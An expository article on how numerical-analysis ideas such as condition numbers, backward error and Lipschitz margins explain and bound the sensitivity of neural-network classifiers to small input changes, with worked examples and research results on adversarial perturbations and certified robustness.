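# Conditioning and error amplification in neural networks: can numerical analysis explain and predict brittle behaviour?

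## Condition numbers and forward and backward error

Numerical analysis is the branch of mathematics that studies computation with approximate numbers. In the 1940s and 1950s, its founders worked out how much a small error in the data or arithmetic can change a result. A neural network is also a computation, a long formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. Its answer sometimes changes when the input, weights or arithmetic have barely changed. For example, an image classifier may switch labels, or a chatbot may comply with a slightly reworded version of a harmful request it had refused. The question is whether the older theory can explain this brittleness, and whether computing its quantities in advance can predict where a network will fail.

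How sensitive a network is is a separate question from how sensitive it should be, and measured sensitivity may or may not predict failures. Even a correct computation, such as subtraction, can be extremely sensitive.

### Forward and backward error

If x̂ approximates the correct value x, the absolute error is |x̂ − x| and the relative error is |x̂ − x| / |x|. The relative error is usually more informative. *On the Condition of Numerical Problems and the Numbers that Measure It* gives the example of an absolute error of 1, which hardly matters when the correct value is a million but can change the sign of the result when it is 0.001.

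The relative error of a vector, or list of numbers, can be normwise or componentwise. The normwise error is ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where the norm ‖·‖ is a rule that gives each vector a single length. The Euclidean norm of (3, 4) is 5, and its max norm, the largest entry in absolute value, is 4. The componentwise error is the largest relative error among the entries. The two errors can differ greatly. If (1000, 1) becomes (1000, 2), the relative error is 0.1% in the max norm and 100% componentwise.

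Now let f be the function to compute, x its input, and ŷ the output somebody actually obtained. The forward error is the distance between ŷ and the correct output f(x). The backward error looks at the other end of the computation. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, defines it as the size of the smallest input change for which ŷ would be exactly right:

η(ŷ) = min { ε : ŷ = f(x + Δx) for some Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖ }

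An example on Netlib, an online repository of numerical software, approximates √2 as 1.4. The forward error is about 0.0142. Since 1.4 is exactly the square root of 1.96, the backward error is 2 − 1.96 = 0.04. The relative forward error is about 1%, and the relative backward error is 2%.

A backward error does not always exist. Higham's example is the outer product of two vectors, the table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The rows of such a table are multiples of one another. Once rounding breaks this pattern, no pair of input vectors would produce the computed table exactly.

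### The condition number

What connects the two errors is the condition number, which in its general form goes back to the mathematician John Rice in 1966. Take every input change of relative size at most ε, find the largest relative change in the output, divide it by ε, and let ε shrink to zero. In the notation of Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, this is

cond(f, x) = lim (ε → 0) sup (‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖) ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ / (ε‖f(x)‖)

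where "sup" means the least upper bound over all the permitted changes. Measuring both changes componentwise gives the componentwise version. For a function of one number the formula shrinks to |x f′(x) / f(x)|. The square root has condition number 1/2 at every positive x, so it halves small relative errors. The logarithm has 1/|log x|, which is harmless at x = 10 and about 1000 at x = 1.001.

The rule that links all three quantities takes two lines to derive, and Netlib carries the derivation. Suppose the output obtained is exact for a slightly wrong input, ŷ = f(x + Δx). Over a short distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so ŷ − f(x) ≈ f′(x)Δx. Divide both sides by f(x), then multiply and divide the right-hand side by x:

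(ŷ − f(x)) / f(x) ≈ [x f′(x) / f(x)] · (Δx / x)

The left side is the relative forward error, the factor in square brackets is the condition number up to sign, and the factor to its right is the relative backward error. With several inputs the errors may partly cancel, so the relative forward error is at most the condition number times the relative backward error, up to terms of order the backward error squared. For example, the square root has condition number 1/2, so a relative backward error of 2% corresponds to a relative forward error of about 1%.

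Subtraction is less forgiving. Take a = 1.000 and b = 0.999, with the correct difference 0.001. The worst that relative errors of size ε can do is to push the two numbers apart:

a(1 + ε) − b(1 − ε) = (a − b) + ε(a + b)

The relative change in the difference is ε(a + b)/(a − b), so the componentwise condition number is 1.999/0.001 = 1999, and in the max norm it is 2000. With ε at 0.01%, the inputs become 1.0001 and 0.9989001, and their difference becomes 0.0011999, which is 20% too large. More careful subtraction would give the same result, because the error was already in the inputs. The base-10 logarithm of the condition number is roughly the number of digits of accuracy that can be lost, here a little over three.

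The condition number describes the worst case. An ill-conditioned function, one with a large condition number, can magnify a small change in its inputs, but it does not necessarily magnify every small change. For example, if both inputs to a subtraction are 0.01% too large, their difference is also 0.01% too large.

The large condition number is inherent to subtraction, because any function that reacted much less to its inputs near (1.000, 0.999) would not be subtraction. Whether a network's ill-conditioning at some input is a defect therefore depends on the condition number of the correct function there.

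### Ill-conditioned problems and unstable algorithms

Conditioning is a property of a function and its input, whereas stability is a property of the method used to compute the function. A stable algorithm adds little error beyond what the conditioning makes unavoidable. According to lecture notes from Tulane University, the total error should be no more than about ten times the unavoidable part.

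The unavoidable part includes rounding, since a computer keeps a limited number of digits. The unit roundoff is the largest relative error made in rounding one number to a given format, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, the standard format of scientific computing. For each basic operation, a computer returns the exact result rounded to the format. Machine subtraction is therefore a stable algorithm, even when the subtraction problem is badly conditioned.

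An algorithm can also produce a large error on a well-conditioned problem. For example, computing √(1 + x) − 1 at x = 0.003 has a condition number very close to 1, and the correct answer is 0.0014989. With four significant digits, √1.003 rounds to 1.001, and subtracting 1 gives 0.001, which is 33% too small. The subtraction is ill-conditioned, so it amplifies the rounding error in the square root. The equivalent formula x / (√(1 + x) + 1) avoids that subtraction and, with the same four digits, gives 0.001499, which is correct to within 0.01%.

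The size of an error in an answer does not show whether the problem is ill-conditioned or the method is unstable. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for computing the backward error. The answer 0.0012 for 1.000 − 0.999 is 20% off, but relative changes of 0.0002/1.999, or 0.01%, in the two inputs would make it exactly right. Inputs given to three decimals may be off by 0.05% anyway, so the method has done as well as the data permit. The answer 0.001 to the square-root problem is 33% off, and is exact for x = 1.001² − 1 = 0.002001, a third below the input x. The method is at fault here, because the condition number is near 1 and the backward error is 33%.

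### Turing, von Neumann and Wilkinson

These distinctions arose from concern about errors in Gaussian elimination, the method of solving simultaneous equations by removing one unknown after another. In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling derived an error bound that grows like 4ⁿ⁻¹ for n equations (Dopico, 2012, *Alan Turing and the origins of modern Gaussian elimination*). By that estimate, solving fifty equations would require about thirty extra digits throughout the calculation, and for several years mathematicians looked for other methods.

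Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, showed that the loss of digits was far smaller for an important class of matrices. They concluded that inverting a matrix of order 50 usually loses about ten digits, and one of order 150 about twelve. Turing (1948), in *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes*, studied general matrices and named the condition number. Turing's example starts with the equations 1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2, then replaces the first with the second plus a hundredth of the first. The new pair has exactly the same solution, but its two equations are nearly identical. One of the two condition numbers Turing defined is about 1.02 for the first pair and about 114 for the second.

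In the 1970 Turing lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson (1970) recalled an early encounter with backward error, when he solved twelve equations on a desk calculator during the war, carrying ten figures. He had lost four of them by the last step, so he expected at most six correct figures in the answer. Yet when he put the answer back into the original equations, all twelve agreed to ten figures. Though inaccurate, the answer was the exact solution for right-hand sides that differed from the given ones only in the tenth figure. The same thing happened after the war, when Wilkinson, Turing and two colleagues solved a system of eighteen equations by hand at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

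It took Wilkinson years to make a general tool of this. According to the numerical analysts Hammarling and Higham, he first used it on programs for polynomials and saw its scope only while computing eigenvalues on an early computer, the Pilot ACE. His 1961 theorem on elimination, in Dopico's statement, runs as follows. The computed solution x̂ of Ax = b satisfies (A + ΔA)x̂ = b exactly, with

‖ΔA‖ / ‖A‖ ≤ 3n³uρ

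to first order, where u is the unit roundoff and ρ, the growth factor, compares the largest number that turns up during elimination with the largest in A. There are matrices for which ρ reaches 2ⁿ⁻¹, so Hotelling's exponential growth is real. In practice ρ is almost always small, and people have trusted elimination on the strength of that experience. A worst-case bound can be correct and still forecast ordinary behaviour very badly, which is worth remembering when the bounds concern networks.

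Dopico also gives an extreme example of how far the two errors can differ. For a system of three equations whose matrix has a condition number of about 10²², standard software returns a solution with a relative error of 100% but a backward error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

Sources disagree about who deserves credit for the first backward error analysis. Hammarling and Higham report that Wilkinson credited von Neumann and Goldstine. Dopico reports that Wilkinson credited Wallace Givens, for work from 1954, and considers the relevant passages in the 1940s papers marginal. Turing does state the idea for one method near the end of his paper, where he says that most of the error equals what an error in the original matrix would have caused.

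### A neural network as a function

To apply any of this to a network one has to write the network as a function. The input x is a vector, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the numbers that stand for the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. In the simplest design each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and then passes every entry through a fixed activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. With p layers, Beuzeville and colleagues write this as

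f(x) = φₚ(Aₚ φₚ₋₁(Aₚ₋₁ … φ₁(A₁x) …))

where the A's are the weight matrices and the φ's the activation functions. The outputs of a classifier or a language model are its logits, raw scores for each possible class or next token. A last step turns the logits into a decision, most simply by taking the highest.

Here, the correct output means what this formula gives in exact arithmetic on the intended input, which may not be the answer anyone wanted. Von Neumann and Goldstine listed four sources of error: the mathematical model, the data, the replacement of infinite processes by finite ones, and rounding. They left the model to the science that the problem came from. With a neural network, the model is a large part of the concern. A classifier that labels a picture of a cat and every similar picture "dog" may still be well conditioned.

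Four more definitions are needed.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the subtraction a − b, it is the single row (1, −1) for all a and b.

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Turing called this the "maximum expansion". A matrix that triples the first entry of a vector and halves the second has norm 3.

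The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. For example, a matrix might stretch vectors by 3 along (1, 0) and by 0.5 along (0, 1). The largest singular value is the matrix's norm when vectors are measured by Euclidean length. The condition number of a square matrix usually means the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 6 here, and it describes how sensitive the solution of a linear system is to changes in the system's data. The condition number for multiplying a vector by the matrix depends on the vector, and in this example it is 1 at (1, 0) and 6 at (0, 1).

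The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. ReLU has L = 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line because its slope grows without limit, but between −10 and 10 it has L = 20.

### Three measures of sensitivity

Where f is differentiable, the condition number follows from the Jacobian:

cond(f, x) = ‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

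The Jacobian norm ‖J(x)‖ is the absolute counterpart, output change per unit of input change. Grcar, in *Optimal Sensitivity Analysis of Linear Least Squares*, proves that no smaller coefficient would do in a first-order error bound at x. Both numbers are local: they describe f in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. The Lipschitz constant is absolute as well, but global. It is at least as large as the Jacobian norm at every input, so cond(f, x) can never exceed L‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. In the max norm, some simple functions give these values:

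| Function and input | Jacobian norm | Condition number | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b at (1.000, 0.999) | 2 | 2000 | 2 |
| a − b at (1.000, −0.999) | 2 | about 1 | 2 |
| x² at 3 | 6 | 2 | none |
| x² at 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | none |
| tanh(1000x) at 0.01 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 | 1000 |

Subtraction looks well conditioned by both absolute measures. The function in the last row is a smooth version of a switch that jumps from −1 to 1 as x passes zero. At x = 0.01, its two local measures are nearly zero, but decreasing x by 0.02 reverses the sign of the output. Only the Lipschitz constant reflects the steep change near zero, and it has the same value at x = 50, far from the jump.

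All three also depend on which quantities are allowed to vary. Beuzeville and colleagues let the weights vary along with the input, which gives the same network a different Jacobian and condition number than when only the input varies. The rule linking forward and backward error holds only if all its terms refer to the same kind of change.

A classifier's decision stays constant until it jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and a condition number computed from it is uninformative. Analysts therefore work with the logits, whose sensitivity is an imperfect substitute. Multiplying every logit by ten increases the Jacobian norm tenfold without changing which logit is highest. Adding 100 to each of two logits of 1.000 and 0.999 reduces the condition number by a factor of about a hundred, also without changing the decision. The decision depends on the sign of the difference between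 the logits. In the original pair, lowering the first and raising the second by about 0.05% is enough to make them equal. Backward error avoids this difficulty because it needs no derivative. For a label the network did not give, it is the size of the smallest input change that would produce that label. People searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, are trying to find such a change.

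## Backward error as the smallest change that alters a network's answer

Backward error measures an answer against the correct solution of some problem, and for a trained network that problem could be either of two things. The first is to compute F, the network's formula evaluated exactly with its trained weights (the f of the previous section). The second is to compute g, the function people wanted the network to perform. For a picture x of a handwritten digit, F(x) is a list of ten logits whose highest entry gives the network's label, while g(x) is the digit a person would read. Nobody can write g down as a formula, which is why people train a network.

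### The network's function and the intended behaviour

Whether a network's brittleness is ill-conditioning or instability depends on whether the problem is to compute F, where the method is the arithmetic, or g, where the method is the whole network. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, call the vulnerability of classifiers to tiny changes an example of ill-conditioning. That is right for F, which changes steeply near the input however precise the arithmetic is. But g is not sensitive there, because a person reads the same digit before and after the change. Judged against g, the network is an unstable method for a well-conditioned problem, like the formula √(1 + x) − 1 in the previous section, which a better formula could replace. More exact arithmetic would not make such a network stable, though different weights might.

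In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too faint for a person to notice could alter an image classifier's label. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define such adversarial examples using both the network and the true labelling g. In their example, g is +1 for a panda, −1 for a wombat and 0 for a picture of neither, such as pure noise. For a picture x that the network labels correctly, another picture x′ is an adversarial example with perturbation δ if it lies within δ of x, g gives both pictures the same nonzero value, and the network gets x′ wrong. The definition needs g to have a value at x′, even though x′ is an altered picture unlike anything in the training data. People can supply that value for a panda with faint noise on it.

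A classifier can pass every test and still fail in this way. Suppose an input is two numbers (x₁, x₂), the correct answer g is the sign of x₁, and the trained classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. If x₂ = 0 in all the data anybody has collected, the classifier is always right on that data. At (1, 0), no change shorter than 1 can alter the correct answer. But at (0.99, −0.1), which is about 0.1 away, the classifier computes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and its answer flips. Petersen and Zech prove that, for linear classifiers in general, a correctly classified input has an adversarial example whenever it lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one.

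Let r_F(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that alters the network's label, and r_g(x) the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label. In the toy case they are about 0.1 and 1. A network is brittle at x when r_F(x) is small and r_g(x) is larger.

### Tasks that are rightly sensitive

A small r_F is not a fault when r_g is just as small. "Delete everything except the photos" and "delete everything including the photos" differ by one word, and a system that treated them alike would get at least one of them wrong. One word can also decide whether a request is safe to help with.

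Bastounis and colleagues give a mathematical example. Points lie at random on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the right label is "north" where the coordinate x₁ is positive and "south" where it is negative. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

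P(|x₁| ≥ n^(−1/4)) ≤ 1/√n

Suppose each input is a point on a sphere, and its correct label depends on which hemisphere it is in. If each input has 10,000 numbers, as a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image does, at most 1% of the points lie a tenth of the radius or more from the equator. A step of about that length can therefore move nearly any point into the other hemisphere and change its correct label, so any accurate classifier has to be about as sensitive to small changes.

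Various researchers have used results of this kind to explain adversarial examples. But a step across the true equator is not an adversarial example in Petersen and Zech's sense, because the true label g changes too. For brittleness, the classifier must also be slightly wrong. Suppose its equator is tilted slightly from the true one. By symmetry, half of the points it labels correctly lie nearer to its own equator than to the true one, and each of those has an adversarial example, usually less than 0.1 away. Photographs are a clearer case of undue sensitivity. In an illustration from the same survey, an invisible change switches a network's label from "peacock" to "scorpion", although the image still shows a peacock.

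### Networks that are too insensitive

The opposite fault, in which a large change to the input leaves the answer the same, also occurs, often in the same networks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, as many as the picture itself contains, without losing any information. The first 1,000 are the logits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the predicted label depends only on these. The researchers combined the logits of photograph A with the remaining numbers of photograph B and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like B but had exactly the logits of A.

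This classifier had an ordinary error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a common design. The researchers also tested ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards, by adjusting one picture until its logits nearly matched those of a different picture. They attributed much of the problem to the standard training objective, which rewards logits that predict the label but does not reward using every feature relevant to it. A condition number of F cannot reveal this fault because it measures how much F changes, not how much it should have changed.

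Those pairs of pictures can be far apart. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found the same fault over short distances, in networks designed to resist small changes. In one example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly robust networks still label it 3.

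To find such cases, the researchers took a digit, looked for the closest digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it. They also altered some digits by hand. A panel of people then labelled the results. One of the attacked networks has been proven to keep the correct label of the original digit for 87% of the test digits, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On altered digits within that limit, the network agreed with the panel 60% of the time when a program had made the alterations. When people had made them, it agreed 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

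The proof correctly showed that r_F is at least 0.4 for most digits, but r_g is below 0.4 for many of them. A limit of 0.4 is large, since at 0.5 any picture can become uniform grey. The program changed what people read in 37% of its attempts at a limit of 0.4, and in 21% at 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more prone to this fault than undefended ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that training for robustness to small changes made classifiers more prone to it.

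A better way of measuring distance offers no general shortcut to r_g. Under an ideal distance, every picture would be closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

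### What a small backward error excuses

The backward error depends on how we read the problem. The definition already given applies when we measure against F. If we measure against g instead, the backward error is the size of the smallest change to x that would make the network's label correct.

Suppose a network labels a 3 as a 5. If the 3 was carelessly written and one more short stroke would have made it a 5, the backward error against g is small, because the network's label is correct for a nearby image. As with the three-decimal subtraction in the previous section, this excuses the error to the extent that the input was uncertain. If instead the 3 is clearly written and somebody has added faint noise, no nearby image is a 5, so the backward error against g is large. The backward error against F may still be zero, because the computer may have evaluated F exactly.

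A small backward error against F therefore shows only that the arithmetic is not at fault, as a later section on rounding discusses. A small backward error against g justifies the network's answer only where the input could easily have been different. A typed instruction leaves little room for such variation. If a system reads "except the photos" and deletes the photos, its response would suit an instruction that differs by one word, but the user typed the right word.

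### The smallest adversarial change

In these examples the answer was already in hand. One can also start from an answer that the network does not give and ask how far away it is. Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, used this to carry Wilkinson's notion over to neural networks. Let y = F(x) be the logits at x. Any other list of logits ŷ has a backward error, measured here as a length ‖Δx‖ and not relative to ‖x‖. To make the network answer with label c, the exact logits do not matter as long as entry c is the highest. So take the smallest backward error over every ŷ of that kind:

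r_c(x) = min { ‖Δx‖ : F(x + Δx) = ŷ and ŷ_c ≥ ŷ_i for every i }

The smallest r_c(x) over all labels c other than the current one is r_F(x). (At the minimum itself the two highest logits are equal, and the label changes just beyond it.) The smallest adversarial perturbation is therefore, by definition, a backward error against F, provided that the right label stays the same. A small value means that another answer is close by, which is a problem if that answer is wrong, whereas in rounding analysis a small backward error is a sign that the method is good.

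Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, credit earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues with formalising this minimisation, and say that in general it is too complex to solve directly. Even verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. The older theory of backward error supplies ready-made tools for approximating the answer, and the condition number to use alongside it.

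The approximation replaces F by a straight-line version of itself. For a small change, F(x + Δx) ≈ y + JΔx, where J is the Jacobian at x. The requirement F(x + Δx) = ŷ then becomes

JΔx = ŷ − y

For MNIST, J has 10 rows, one for each logit, and 784 columns, one for each pixel of a picture 28 pixels square. Ten equations in 784 unknowns generally have infinitely many solutions. The shortest is

Δx = J⁺(ŷ − y)

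where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, the matrix that picks out the shortest solution of such a system. When no row of J is a combination of the others, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. It remains to choose ŷ, by making ‖J⁺(ŷ − y)‖ as small as possible while keeping entry c the highest. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, for which good software has long existed.

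For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs and two logits, which are 1.0 and 0.4 at x. The higher logit increases by 3 per unit of the first input, the lower increases by 4 per unit of the second, and neither depends on the other input. The label changes once the gap of 0.6 between the logits closes. The shortest change to x that closes it is (−0.072, 0.096), which has length 0.12 and brings both logits to 0.784.

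The straight-line version is only roughly right for a real network, so the computed change may not alter the label. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, therefore treat it as a direction and look for the shortest step in that direction that does alter the label. (This is Desmond Higham, not the Nicholas Higham of the previous section.) A more accurate version, also from 2021, takes small steps and recomputes J after each. Both methods give an upper bound on r_F, because a smaller change that alters the label may exist. Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues describe their perturbations as optimal by construction, which can be true of the linearised problem. However, Beerens and Higham found considerably smaller changes by iterating, so the single-step formula is not optimal for the network itself.

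### Changing only the ink

A Euclidean limit on the change lets every pixel vary, and the altered digits tend to have a smudged background. Beerens and Higham replaced it with a componentwise limit, under which each pixel may change only by a proportion of its own value:

|Δxᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ| for every pixel i

Background pixels in MNIST are exactly zero, so changing each pixel by a proportion of its value can alter only the ink. In one example, the network labels a 7 as an 8, although the background stays clean and the digit still looks like a 7 with slightly uneven ink. Such a change is easier to mistake for the effect of a blotchy pen than a haze over the whole image would be.

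Minimising ε was a poor way to keep the change inconspicuous. If one pixel has to change by some percentage, all the others can change by as much without increasing ε, so large areas of black turned grey. The researchers got subtler results by minimising the Euclidean length of the change while still holding the background fixed.

The experiments used three networks. The main one had a single hidden layer of 100 units with the smooth activation function tanh, and it labelled 97% of the test digits correctly. Replacing tanh with ReLU gave the same accuracy and made little difference to the attacks. The third was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and it reached 99%. It was harder to fool than the other two when any pixel could change, but when only the ink could change, most digits were just as vulnerable. A comparison of two networks by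 r_F can therefore depend on which changes count as small.

With ink-only changes, the easiest wrong label for a 9 was 4 in 63% of cases. Beerens and Higham point out that one common way of writing a 4 looks like a 9 with the top of its loop missing. The network's nearest alternatives resemble the ones a person would name, but much too small a change is enough to produce them.

### Whether the condition number predicts the smallest change

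Finding the smallest change requires solving an optimisation problem for every input, while the condition number requires only the Jacobian at that input. Beerens and Higham tested whether the condition number could be used instead, on 1,000 digits that the tanh network labelled correctly. For each digit they computed the condition number of F in the Euclidean norm and the relative size of the smallest successful change they could find. Digits with larger condition numbers tended to need smaller changes, with a correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling straight line.

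For the ink-only changes, they used a componentwise condition number, ‖ |J| |x| ‖/‖F(x)‖ in the max norm, where |J| and |x| contain the absolute values of the entries of J and x. Its correlation was −0.33 with the largest relative change in any pixel and −0.34 with the relative Euclidean length of the change.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. If the two quantities were jointly normal, the correlation would also determine how often comparing their condition numbers would identify the more fragile of two random digits. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

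| Permitted change and measure of its size | Correlation | Variation accounted for | More fragile digit picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel, Euclidean length | −0.52 | 27% | 67% |
| Ink only, largest relative change | −0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Ink only, Euclidean length | −0.34 | 12% | 61% |

With 1,000 digits, chance is not a credible explanation for correlations of this size. The condition number would help someone find the most fragile tenth of a large collection, but it is a poor predictor for a single digit. It also gives no threshold for calling an input safe. Beerens and Higham found that a realistic change that alters the network's answer was very likely to exist for any input, so they propose the condition number only as a guide to relative sensitivity.

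They suggest that the ink-only correlations are weaker because ink-only changes have to be larger. The condition number describes the slope of F at x, and the straight-line approximation based on that slope is less accurate by the time the label changes. The function tanh(1000x) in the previous section is an extreme case, nearly flat at 0.01 and very steep a short distance away. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is right, the correlation should be stronger among the digits that need only small changes.

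Linearisation is probably not the full explanation, because the condition number also leaves out how far ahead the winning logit is. In the two-input example, raising the lower logit from 0.4 to 0.94 would cut the smallest change that alters the answer from 0.12 to 0.012. The condition number would fall by about a fifth, when it should rise to reflect the greater fragility.

Part of the weakness may come from the test. To first order, the smallest change is inversely proportional to the sensitivity, but a Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. If the condition numbers were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the smallest changes were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the condition numbers would predict the changes perfectly, yet the correlation would be −0.90 rather than −1. The measured changes are also only upper bounds on the smallest ones, which adds noise. A correlation between ranks or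 logarithms would test the theory more fairly.

Beuzeville and colleagues cite the result to support the broader claim that adversarial attacks work better on networks with high condition numbers, and they expect well-conditioned networks to be more robust. They may be right, but all 1,000 digits went through one network, so the correlations only show which digits are more fragile within it. Testing the broader claim would require comparing networks.

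## Margins: how far an input lies from a different decision

The condition number that Beerens and Higham tested does not account for how far the winning logit is ahead, and the condition number of the decision itself is no more useful. Cucker (2014) points out in *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* that the condition number of any function with finitely many possible answers is infinite on the boundaries between answers and 0 everywhere else, so it is 0 both for an input just beside a boundary and for one far from any boundary.

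A more useful measure combines the sensitivity of the logits with the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest.

### Scaling and shifting the logits

Suppose a classifier has two input coordinates and two logits. At an input x of length 1, the logits are 1.0 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.6. The first logit rises by 3 per unit of the first coordinate, and the second rises by 3 per unit of the second coordinate. The Jacobian norm is therefore 3 everywhere, and the Lipschitz constant is also 3. The shortest change that makes the logits equal lowers the first coordinate by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which brings both logits to 0.7. The length of this change is about 0.14.

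Multiplying both logits by ten at every input raises the margin to 6 and the Jacobian norm to 30. The same logit is still highest at every input, so changing the decision still takes an input change of 0.14. The classifier would wrongly appear ten times more fragile if judged by its Jacobian alone, or ten times safer if judged by its margin alone.

Adding 100 to both of the original logits doesn't change the margin, the Jacobian or any decision. But the condition number of the logits, ‖x‖ ‖J(x)‖/‖F(x)‖, falls from about 2.8 to 0.02, because the length of F(x) grows from 1.08 to 142. The table also includes the probability of the top class under softmax. Softmax is the usual rule for turning logits into probabilities, and it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

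| Quantity at x | Original logits | Multiplied by ten | Increased by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Jacobian norm | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Condition number of the logits | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the top class | 65% | 99.8% | 65% |
| Smallest change that alters the decision | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A small Lipschitz constant is not by itself evidence of robustness. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing all of a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of at most 1 and the same accuracy and robustness to attack.

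Attack designers also have to allow for rescaling and shifting of the logits. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, prove that their attack finds the same altered input after either change. For another attack, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Neither change affects this ratio, but it contains only logits, so it doesn't measure how far the input would have to move to change the decision. That requires dividing the margin by a sensitivity to the input.

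### The certified radius

Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, the margin at x is m, and the input changes by δ. Let a be the resulting change in the highest logit and b the change in any one of the others. Both are entries of the change in F, so

a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖²

The lead of the highest logit over the other one changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², which is at most 2(a² + b²),

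|a − b| ≤ √2 L‖δ‖

The lead was at least m to begin with, so it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L)

This argument works for every rival logit, so no change shorter than m/(√2 L), the certified radius, can alter the decision. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 3, the radius is 0.6/(1.414 × 3), or about 0.14. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, and adding the same constant to every logit changes neither, so the radius stays the same.

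In the example above, the certified radius equals the smallest change that alters the decision. The example is the worst case in the derivation, where one logit falls by exactly as much as the other rises. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) confirms that no larger radius is valid for every network with the same m and L. In the max norm, the corresponding radius is m/(2L).

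For most networks the bound is pessimistic. If the two logits always rose and fell together, the decision would never change, but the formula could still give 0.14. A sharper version replaces √2 L with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the top logit and each rival, and takes the smallest resulting radius. In the two-input example of the previous section, the margin was also 0.6, but the logits had slopes of 3 and 4, so L is 4 and the simple formula gives 0.106. The difference between the logits changes by at most 5 per unit of input, so the sharper version gives 0.12, which is the exact distance.

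*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) brought the bound into deep learning and built a training method on it. During training, the method adds √2 cL to every logit except the correct one, where c is the desired radius. To classify an input correctly, the network must then put the correct logit ahead of the others by more than √2 cL, which guarantees a certified radius above c. For L, the method uses an upper bound computed from the layers, as explained in the next section.

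For a small image classifier trained in the ordinary way, the median certified radius was 0.012, about the effect of changing several pixels by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attack on the same network needed a median change of 0.97, about 80 times as much. Overestimating L accounted for a factor of about 40. Even when the researchers used the steepest slope they could find near each input, the radius was smaller than the attack's by a factor of about 1.8. With the new training method, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, more than the median change that fooled the ordinary network, and successful attacks were typically 1.72 times as large as the certified radius.

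Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is extremely large, the best network under their objective gives every input the same answer. No attack can change that answer, but the network is useless as a classifier.

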